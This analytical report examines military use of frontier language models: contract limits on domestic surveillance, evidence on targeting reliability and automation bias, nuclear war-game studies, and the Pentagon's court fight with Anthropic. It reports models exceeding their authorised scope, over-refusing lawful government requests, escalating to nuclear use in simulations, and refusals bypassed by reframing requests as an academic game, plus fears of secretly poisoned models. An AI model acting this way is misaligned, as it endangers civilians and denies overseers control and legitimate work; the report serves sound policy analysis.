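In comments that thezvi reproduces, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, described how a determined government lawyer could get around the amendment. The amendment cites FISA, where "surveillance" has a technical meaning centred on intercepting communications. Analysing records that somebody has already bought and sold would fall outside that meaning. "Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder to escape, but Carson's imaginary lawyer argues that both imply watching someone over time. A single question, such as who had a Samsung phone near a certain street in Tulsa on 2 March, would then be neither.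 The lawyer would also argue that the phrase "the Department understands" might be weaker than a plain prohibition.

Carson was playing devil's advocate. He thinks the amendment is an improvement if both sides act in good faith, since it restricts something that current law leaves open. His reading may also reconcile two accounts of the Pentagon's position. OpenAI says the Pentagon told the company that mass domestic surveillance is illegal and that the department had no plans to conduct any. Yet with Anthropic, by thezvi's account, the department insisted on the right to analyse bulk data about Americans. These accounts can both be true if the department doesn't regard analysing purchased data as surveillance.

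The mosque search is a harder case for Carson's lawyer than the Tulsa question, because a search covering a year of Fridays looks a good deal like tracking. OpenAI could argue that the analyst had broken the contract, and its classifiers might catch the request, since the coordinates would show that the phones were in the United States. Cloud-only deployment would not hinder the analyst, because this kind of analysis already runs in a data centre. An agency such as the NSA would need a new agreement with OpenAI before it could run the search. Outsiders do not know what OpenAI would ask for in return, or whether it would announce the agreement.

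Under Google's reported contract, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance. If Bullock is right that those words aren't binding, the only remaining test is whether the search is lawful. The office that bought the data would decide that, on the advice of the Pentagon's own lawyers.

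## Whether today's models are reliable enough for weapons and targeting

Anthropic's limit on weapons depends on Amodei's claim that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic's terms allow models to suggest targets, and Amodei presumably thinks they are reliable enough for that as long as somebody checks the suggestions.

A model used for weapons or targeting could mistake a civilian for a soldier, go beyond its orders or escalate a conflict. The people in charge could also approve its suggestions without really checking them. Researchers have published a good deal about escalation but much less about how well frontier models identify targets, even though that ability matters most for a drone that picks its own targets.

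### What language models did in Venezuela and Iran

Most of what outsiders know comes from newspaper reports that cite unnamed sources. The best-documented system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, named after Project Maven. It combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence, and Claude is one of its components.

Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of possible targets during preparations for the war against Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The system also analysed the results of strikes. US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, and accounts that credit Claude with identifying about 1,000 seem to have confused that figure with the hundreds it suggested.

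The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds, citing The Guardian, that Palantir's Maven system recommends which weapon to use and applies automated reasoning to the legal grounds for a strike. It is unclear whether Claude or another part of Maven does each of these jobs.

The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, "target identification" and simulated battles. The Business Times' *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026) objects that nobody has disclosed what those terms meant in practice. Target identification could mean supporting analysts by summarising reports about a missile site they already knew, or it could mean proposing a building no analyst had considered, which comes close to selecting a target. A ranked list of hundreds of targets with coordinates suggests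 that Claude did more than summarise, but none of these accounts describes it ordering or launching a strike.

Even less is public about Venezuela. US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured President Nicolás Maduro, but it is unclear from the reports what they used it for. In June, a senior Pentagon official said that the US had used Musk's model, Grok, in its strikes in Iran, according to *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. That statement alone doesn't show whether Grok helped to choose targets.

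On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children. Iranian state media had earlier reported 165 deaths. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news outlets, and according to reports, outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI were to blame. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

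No public evidence shows that a language model proposed the school in Minab as a target. If old data caused the strike, a better model working from the same data could have made the same mistake. And if an officer approved the attack, it was the kind of use that Anthropic permits, so the company's limit on autonomous weapons would not have prevented it.

### Misidentified targets and the base-rate problem

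In the Vals AI test, a Claude model often marked a school as a military target, which shows that a frontier model can get an important case badly wrong. The test doesn't give an error rate for real operations, where the mix of targets and the supporting intelligence would differ.

In tests from before Palantir added Claude to Maven, the system's image recognition software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its training images came mostly from deserts, and it did worse in other terrain. Those results concern an earlier kind of AI, but a language model that relies on such software for information about the battlefield will inherit its errors.

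Much better accuracy would still not be enough for some tasks, because combatants are often a tiny share of the people a system looks at. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region has 1,000,000 inhabitants and 1,000 of them are combatants. A classifier is right 99 per cent of the time about each group. It flags 990 of the 1,000 combatants. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,000 people, which is 9,990. Of the 10,980 people it flags, only 990 are combatants:

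**990 ÷ (990 + 9,990) ≈ 9%**

Raising the accuracy helps, but it takes a lot to make the list trustworthy:

| Right about each group (invented) | Combatants flagged | Others flagged | Combatants as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 999 | 50% |
| 99.99% | about 1,000 | about 100 | 91% |

If human reviewers check the people flagged in the first row, catching 90 per cent of the false flags and keeping every true one, 990 combatants and 999 other people remain on the list, so about half of those left are combatants. If the reviewers are hurried and catch only 20 per cent of the false flags, the share of combatants rises from 9 to 11 per cent. An attack system with no reviewers would act on the original list, where 9 per cent are combatants.

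The same classifier would be far safer at a front-line position with 900 combatants and 100 other people, where it would flag 891 combatants and one other person. A model's reliability for targeting therefore depends on where and against whom it is used. The first case resembles a search through phone records for suspected militants, while the second is much closer to a drone over a trench line. A developer who quotes a single accuracy figure for both leaves out the most important number, the proportion of combatants among the people being classified.

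### Acting outside instructions

A weapon may identify targets perfectly and still attack outside the area its commander set, or keep attacking after the authorised period ends. Frontier models have had trouble staying within their authority in other work. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model was more advanced than the one OpenAI already sold, so newer models are not automatically better at staying within their instructions.

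The result may not carry over to weapons. An AI agent doing office or programming work typically has many tools and a loosely worded goal, and it can take hundreds of steps that nobody foresaw. Engineers could give a model in a weapon far less freedom. It might only be able to answer "tank" or "not a tank", while separate, much simpler software blocks any shot outside a fixed area. This design wouldn't depend on the model following instructions.

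A company would want a frontier model in a weapon mainly for its flexibility, such as its ability to direct a group of drones from an order in plain English. The more of that flexibility the designers keep, the more relevant the failures of office agents become. A drone operator may also lose the radio link and be unable to interrupt the model, which rarely happens to someone supervising a programming agent.

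### Escalation in war games

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in a war game. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but later researchers have built on the study's design.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate game at King's College London with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear-armed superpower through a crisis. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out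 nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident.

The results, as shares of each model's games, were:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7%, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, after simulated accidents |

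In 95 per cent of the games both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising the alert level, which is very different from firing a weapon. Only one of the all-out nuclear wars was a model's deliberate choice. It is more alarming that models used tactical weapons and that none ever chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios. Still, a tester who saw only the open-ended games would have thought the model fairly cautious.

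*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, had more reassuring results. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. Changing the countries and adding sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

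Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the gap between 64 per cent and under 2 per cent probably comes mostly from the set-up. Payne counted a game if the model used a nuclear weapon on any turn, and a long game gives it many chances to do so. His models were also playing to win a contest, while those in the benchmark answered a single question as advisers. Neither set-up is much like how a military staff would use a model.

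Other results are mixed. In the geopolitical scenarios of *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose the riskiest option once in more than 700 valid decisions. In an earlier US–China war game by Lamparth and colleagues, models could be more aggressive than the national security experts they were compared with.

For weapons, the inconsistency of the models' answers in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues matters more than their average aggression. When the researchers gave a model the same crisis prompt five times, with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Part of this inconsistency comes from a setting that adds randomness, which a military user could turn down. The researchers also had no human answers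 for comparison, and experts might disagree with one another about as often.

Small changes to a prompt can also change how models behave. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the last round of a fictional conflict in which only their side had nuclear weapons and retaliation was impossible. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, with nothing else changed. Several models had refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, but all nine took part once the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game. This should concern any company that relies on refusals to enforce a red line.

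These experiments mostly test whether a model would make a good adviser in a crisis. A drone that identifies vehicles doesn't decide whether to threaten a nuclear strike, though it could start a crisis by firing at the wrong border post. The war games give reason to doubt that a model that behaved well in one test will behave the same way when the wording or the situation changes, but they don't prove Amodei's claim.

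### People who approve what the machine suggests

If the person who has to decide on each attack merely clicks "approve", the use that Anthropic permits has most of the dangers of the one it forbids. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine too much "automation bias", and the tendency to reject its advice even when it is good "algorithm aversion".

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found very strong automation bias. In their first experiment, 135 people acted as drone operators. They saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol, and then had to recall which symbol one of the images had carried. A humanlike robot then gave its opinion, which the participants did not know was random. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time.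 Their initial accuracy was 72.1 per cent, but it fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed, little better than chance.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the AI's wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. They had questioned the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so growing familiarity with AI may explain part of the gap.

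*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes experiments with serving personnel and a close copy of a real targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part were averse to the AI's advice rather than too trusting of it, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, a co-author of what appears to be the same study, says that participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that giving participants more detail removed the difference. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

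Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what people could check. Holbrook's participants could compare the robot's opinion only with a fading memory. The cadets could look at the aircraft's wings again, and Kahn's team measured automation bias only in rounds where the picture contained the answer. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when each correction took extra work.

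An officer in a real war may resemble Holbrook's participants more than the military studies suggest. He often can't see the building himself, and the system selects the evidence he sees. He may also have hundreds of cases to get through, while people in an experiment see a few and know that nobody will die. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate. In Iran they may have had more time than the figure of 1,000 strikes in a day implies, because planners had started the target list before the war.

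The best-known example from combat is disputed. Early reports on Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to find suspected militants, claimed that operators approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that reporting was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, the failure was in policy, because commanders who order their staff to act on a 90 per cent match will kill many of the wrong people even if every operator is alert and sceptical.

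Experiments of this type also miss cases in which the AI leaves something out. War on the Rocks (2026) describes how a system that sorts information can narrow a commander's choices before he knows a choice has been made. He can't tell, for example, that the system ranked a warning about a nearby school too low to appear on his screen. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission.

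The advocacy group ARI goes too far when it claims in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that operational pressure systematically turns supervision into rubber-stamping. Trained people resist bad advice quite well when they have time and independent evidence. But the published experiments have not reproduced the conditions of a targeting cell during a war, so we can't assume that people resist bad advice as well there.

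Shereshevsky is more worried about the volume of targets than bias. In his illustration, a human staff might find a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce fifty a day. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and until now armies have left many alone because they could not find or process them all. A perfectly accurate system would remove that restraint, so better accuracy could reduce mistakes per strike and still lead to more destruction.

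### The case that machines could do better

People also make terrible mistakes in war. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. In this case human control was the problem, and more trust in the system would have saved the passengers.

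Narrow automatic systems have long been used in air defence. The Phalanx gun works partly because its task is so restricted. An object flying straight at a warship at missile speed is nearly always a missile, so almost everything the gun flags is a real target. Such systems still fail, however. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery misidentified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

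AI can also make targeting staffs far more productive. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Kahn's team cites her for the finding that twenty people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than two thousand in the Iraq war. Commanders could use the saved time to check each target more carefully, but they may prefer to use it for more strikes.

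A purpose-built weapon might outperform both a tired operator and a general-purpose language model. Its designers could train a small vision system on a few types of vehicle, confirm each sighting with a second sensor and restrict attacks to an area with few civilians. Amodei doesn't deny this. His claim is about frontier models, so a good narrow weapon would not refute it, and the Pentagon can buy one without Anthropic's help. This argument is much stronger against people who want to ban all autonomous weapons as unreliable.

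It does expose a weakness in comparing a model with perfection. If an army will attack a column of tanks anyway, the model should be judged by whether it would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers who would otherwise do the job. There isn't yet enough public evidence to tell whether frontier models would. Amodei's claim is therefore plausible but unproven, and since a wrong guess would kill civilians, whoever wants to deploy such a weapon should have to produce the evidence.

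### Test results that would answer the objection

A sensible test of Amodei's claim would use one particular job, such as finding armoured vehicles in open country, and give the model and experienced crews the same sensor data. The model should make no more wrongful attacks than the crews and not miss many more real targets. The test cases would need a realistic share of civilians, as well as bad weather, damaged sensors, decoys and soldiers trying to surrender. An enemy will also attack the software, so a hostile team should try to deceive it.

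Showing that a system rarely makes errors takes many trials. If it makes none in n independent trials, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n. A thousand trials without an error would therefore still allow an error rate of about 0.3 per cent. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first month in Iran, and at that error rate about 39 of the strikes could have been mistakes. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without an error, and those trials would have to resemble the real war and cover more than a few situations.

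Testers would also have to repeat identical cases to see whether the answer changes, and check that the weapon stops when its time runs out, when it leaves its area or when its operator calls it back. The results would hold only for the version they tested. Hegseth's demand for the newest models within 30 days of release makes such testing difficult, because testers would have to repeat most of the work for each new model. Neither the Pentagon nor the companies can test the models properly alone, because the Pentagon has the sensor data and the companies have the models. The Pentagon had turned down Anthropic's offer of joint research.

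Passing these tests would remove Amodei's objection about reliability, but not his worry about who controls an army of drones that always obey. For weapons that a person supervises, testers should measure the person and the software together. They could add known mistakes to an operator's queue, run it at the pace of a real campaign, and count how many the operator catches. The Pentagon could run that test on Maven today with the officers who already approve its targets.

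## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the two court rulings

Two federal courts have ruled on how the Pentagon treated Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In August 2026, a district judge in California found that the government had illegally punished the company. A month later, an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon keep excluding Claude from its systems. The courts applied different laws to the same events and disagreed about why the Pentagon acted.

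### From the talks to the ultimatum

Anthropic dates the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" to September 2025 in a court filing summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The two sides were discussing the GenAI.mil platform that autumn. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two.

From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the correspondence consistently respectful. On 15 January Amodei wrote that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of all lawful uses.

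The government later emphasized a meeting on 4 December. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer planning an operation would understand that he might have to wait for the company's answer.

The government also relied on a comment about an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software vendor. The district court couldn't tell from the government's papers whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something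 else. Michael did not name any step Anthropic took to stop the use. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company had no objection.

Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on 24 February. The government doesn't dispute Heck's account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over the department. He did not say that Claude was insecure or compromised. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

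Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He would do this under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government make companies prioritise defence orders.

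Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought these threats contradicted each other, because a company can hardly be both a danger to military systems and so valuable that the government must force it to supply them. The Pentagon could answer that a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, which is what makes depending on it dangerous. That answer works if the government fears only that Claude will refuse a task, but not if it also fears sabotage, as it claimed to, since nobody would force a suspected saboteur to keep working on the systems he might sabotage. Hegseth never carried out the threat to compel Anthropic, so no court has decided whether the act could make a company give up its terms of use.

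Amodei published his refusal on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump announced on his social network, Truth Social, that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have covered an army base caterer that used Claude for its accounts. In the same post, he told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

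The Pentagon produced its justification after the posts. On Monday 2 March, the next working day, Michael finished a four-page memorandum on the risk Anthropic posed, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. Michael was still negotiating, and on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were very close to a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

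### One dispute under two laws

Hegseth used two laws that let the government exclude a supplier to protect its own computer systems. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the only earlier publicly reported use of either law was in September 2025.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
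| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Contracts it can reach | The Pentagon's | Potentially those of every federal agency |
| Where a company can challenge it | A federal district court | The appeals court in Washington |
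| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic had to bring cases in two courts because the 2018 act has its own route for legal challenges. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the act files directly with the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, including the president's order, while the case continued. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. Claude's legal status has therefore differed under the two laws since the spring.

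### Judge Lin's ruling in California

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. The 2010 law is about an adversary who might secretly damage a system, and she found that a company openly insisting on contract terms does not fit that description. If officials could treat a supplier as an adversary whenever they found it too stubborn to trust, the law would hardly limit the secretary.

She also found that Hegseth had skipped most of the law's safeguards. The law required him to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He stated that none were available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered any. He did not discuss them in his six identical letters to congressional committees. The Pentagon's own rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

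The government's technical case weakened during the lawsuit. Michael had written in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. On 17 March he told the court that this was reasonably likely. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, he wrote only about the risk from future versions. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a new model. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, and the government produced no evidence that these tests would miss such a change.

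Lin called the decision arbitrary for these reasons and thought the official explanation was a pretext. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because officials publicly labelled the company a danger and barred it from federal work without first giving it a chance to respond. Given that chance, Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for what it said in public.

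The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his post banning all business with Anthropic. They asked Judge Lin to assume that he had not meant what he wrote, but she refused because a company that ignored the post risked losing its own Pentagon contracts.

Lin found that Anthropic had not proved one significant argument, that the president had no legal power at all to order every agency to stop using its products. She still blocked agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory and denied Anthropic due process, so a president who gave a similar order for better reasons, after a fair procedure, might succeed.

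### The appeals court's ruling in Washington

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the appeals court's opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a risk. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) includes a passage from Bloomberg Law that wrongly names Henderson as the author of the majority opinion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse wrongly says she argued that Anthropic met the definition.

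The case depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had listed it with sabotage and malicious code, so it must mean something similarly hostile. The majority disagreed. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Katsas observed that the law uses the word twice in its definition and that the word does not always imply bad intent. The Vanguard USA reports that he read it to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks.

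Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant, because the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also relied on the word "deny", which it thought could describe a company that doesn't let the government use some of its product's abilities (Channel 24, *Суд дозволив Пентагону заблокувати Anthropic через обмеження Claude*, a Ukrainian report based on Ars Technica).

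Henderson thought Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

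The majority's reading of who the law covers is well supported. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law had "an adversary", and courts usually assume that such changes are deliberate. But the new wording could mean only that the law covers American saboteurs as well as foreign ones. It doesn't settle whether openly declared limits count as manipulation. If "manipulation" just means arranging or controlling how a product works, every software company manipulates its product, and the secretary could designate any supplier whose product won't do something he wants. He would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that nothing milder would work, but courts defer heavily to a defense secretary's findings on such questions.

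### Restrictions in the contract or in the model

The courts described the same restrictions differently. Lin treated the two limits as contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Katsas pointed to Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". According to MeriTalk, he wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage".

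Both descriptions are partly right, since before delivery Anthropic trains a model to refuse some requests, but it can't change the model afterwards. The Pentagon needed to know whether the training enforced the two disputed limits, and there is little evidence that it did. PJ Media reports that the appeals court's record describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. None of these requests involved mass surveillance of Americans or an autonomous weapon. The refusals look like the kind of over-cautious mistake that Anthropic built Claude Gov to reduce. The government also kept citing the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which came from the commercial Claude.

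The clause the Pentagon demanded would not have stopped these refusals. If Anthropic had signed on 27 February, the Pentagon's installed model would have refused the same requests the next morning. The government came close to admitting this in California. Its lawyers wrote that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights, and Lin concluded that accepting the clause would not have saved Anthropic from designation. Signing would still have given the Pentagon the right to complain about a refusal and to demand a more compliant model next time.

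The majority's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI, which says it controls its own filters on the Pentagon's classified work. A supplier that can change a filter while officers are using the system seems to "arrange, operate, or control" that system more directly than one that hands over a finished model. The Pentagon has shown no sign of wanting to designate OpenAI. But if OpenAI blocked a use that the Pentagon's lawyers had approved, the secretary would have a strong argument against the company under the September ruling.

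### Punishment for speech or for refusing terms

The courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the government's measures were serious enough to count as retaliation if speech had caused them. They disagreed about whether Anthropic's speech was the cause. Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints. Anthropic had campaigned for limits since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it a large contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when he finally rejected the clause. Katsas dismissed Hegseth's insults about "virtue-signaling" as rhetoric and concluded that the dispute was about a contract.

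Lin noted that Anthropic's terms had not changed either. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years while praising Claude and clearing the company for secret work. In the government's records, nobody called Anthropic a supply chain risk until newspapers had reported the dispute. In his memorandum, Michael complained that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the department and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin thought the government had negotiated quietly with Anthropic while making an example of it in public.

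The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Amodei's refusal of the terms or his criticism of them, because both came in the same statement. Michael's memorandum, written to justify the designation, is better evidence. It supports Lin because it lists the company's press statements, which an official worried only about contract terms had little reason to include. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February supports Katsas, because it required Anthropic to accept the clause. Both motives probably played a part. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon would want to remove Claude from its own systems, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude or why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every firm that sells to the military.

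The rulings are easier to reconcile on the meaning of the two laws than on motive. The appeals majority said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions that the 2010 law requires bad intent and that Anthropic had none. But Lin also found that the designation under the 2010 law was retaliation, and Hegseth signed the other designation the same day. It is hard to believe that he signed one to retaliate and the other only to manage his suppliers.

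The rulings differ partly because they assign the burden of proof differently. Under Lin's test in California, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive, and the government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. When officials have mixed motives, a company can easily meet Lin's test but not Katsas's.

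### Whether commanders can depend on Claude

The government's best argument is that commanders plan around the tools they have, and people may die if one of those tools refuses a lawful task at the wrong moment. That is true even if Anthropic meant well. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Katsas made a similar point at the hearing on 19 May. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," he said, and Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box".

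Thayer thinks Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. The Pentagon would also have to rely on Anthropic's judgment in cases nobody had foreseen. If the company has its own view of what counts as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon, an officer can't be sure in advance what he is allowed to do. Michael's story about the telephone call illustrates this worry.

This is a convincing argument for preferring another supplier, but a less convincing one for treating Anthropic as a special danger. Any large language model can refuse a request or give different answers to the same question, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. The Pentagon can also test a model on the intended tasks before relying on it. Testing won't catch every refusal, but skipping it will cause problems with any supplier's model.

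Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If so, the two limits on these uses would rarely have got in a commander's way. But people could still disagree about what Parnell meant by surveillance, and a military may reasonably want to keep an option it has no present plan to use.

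Anthropic's main answer was that the Pentagon could switch to another supplier, and Amodei offered several times to help it do so. Lin gave this a lot of weight. Officials who no longer trusted Claude could have removed it using their ordinary powers over contracts. The government replied that those powers would not cover Claude inside products that other contractors sell to the Pentagon. This is a real difficulty, because Anthropic's partners supplied much of what the military used. But Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum, and Lin pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontractors. The Pentagon could also have required in its contracts that any AI model in a weapons or targeting system accept all lawful tasks. This would have protected commanders just as well without labeling any company a security threat.

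### What the dispute cost each side

Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers asked the company about the measures. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

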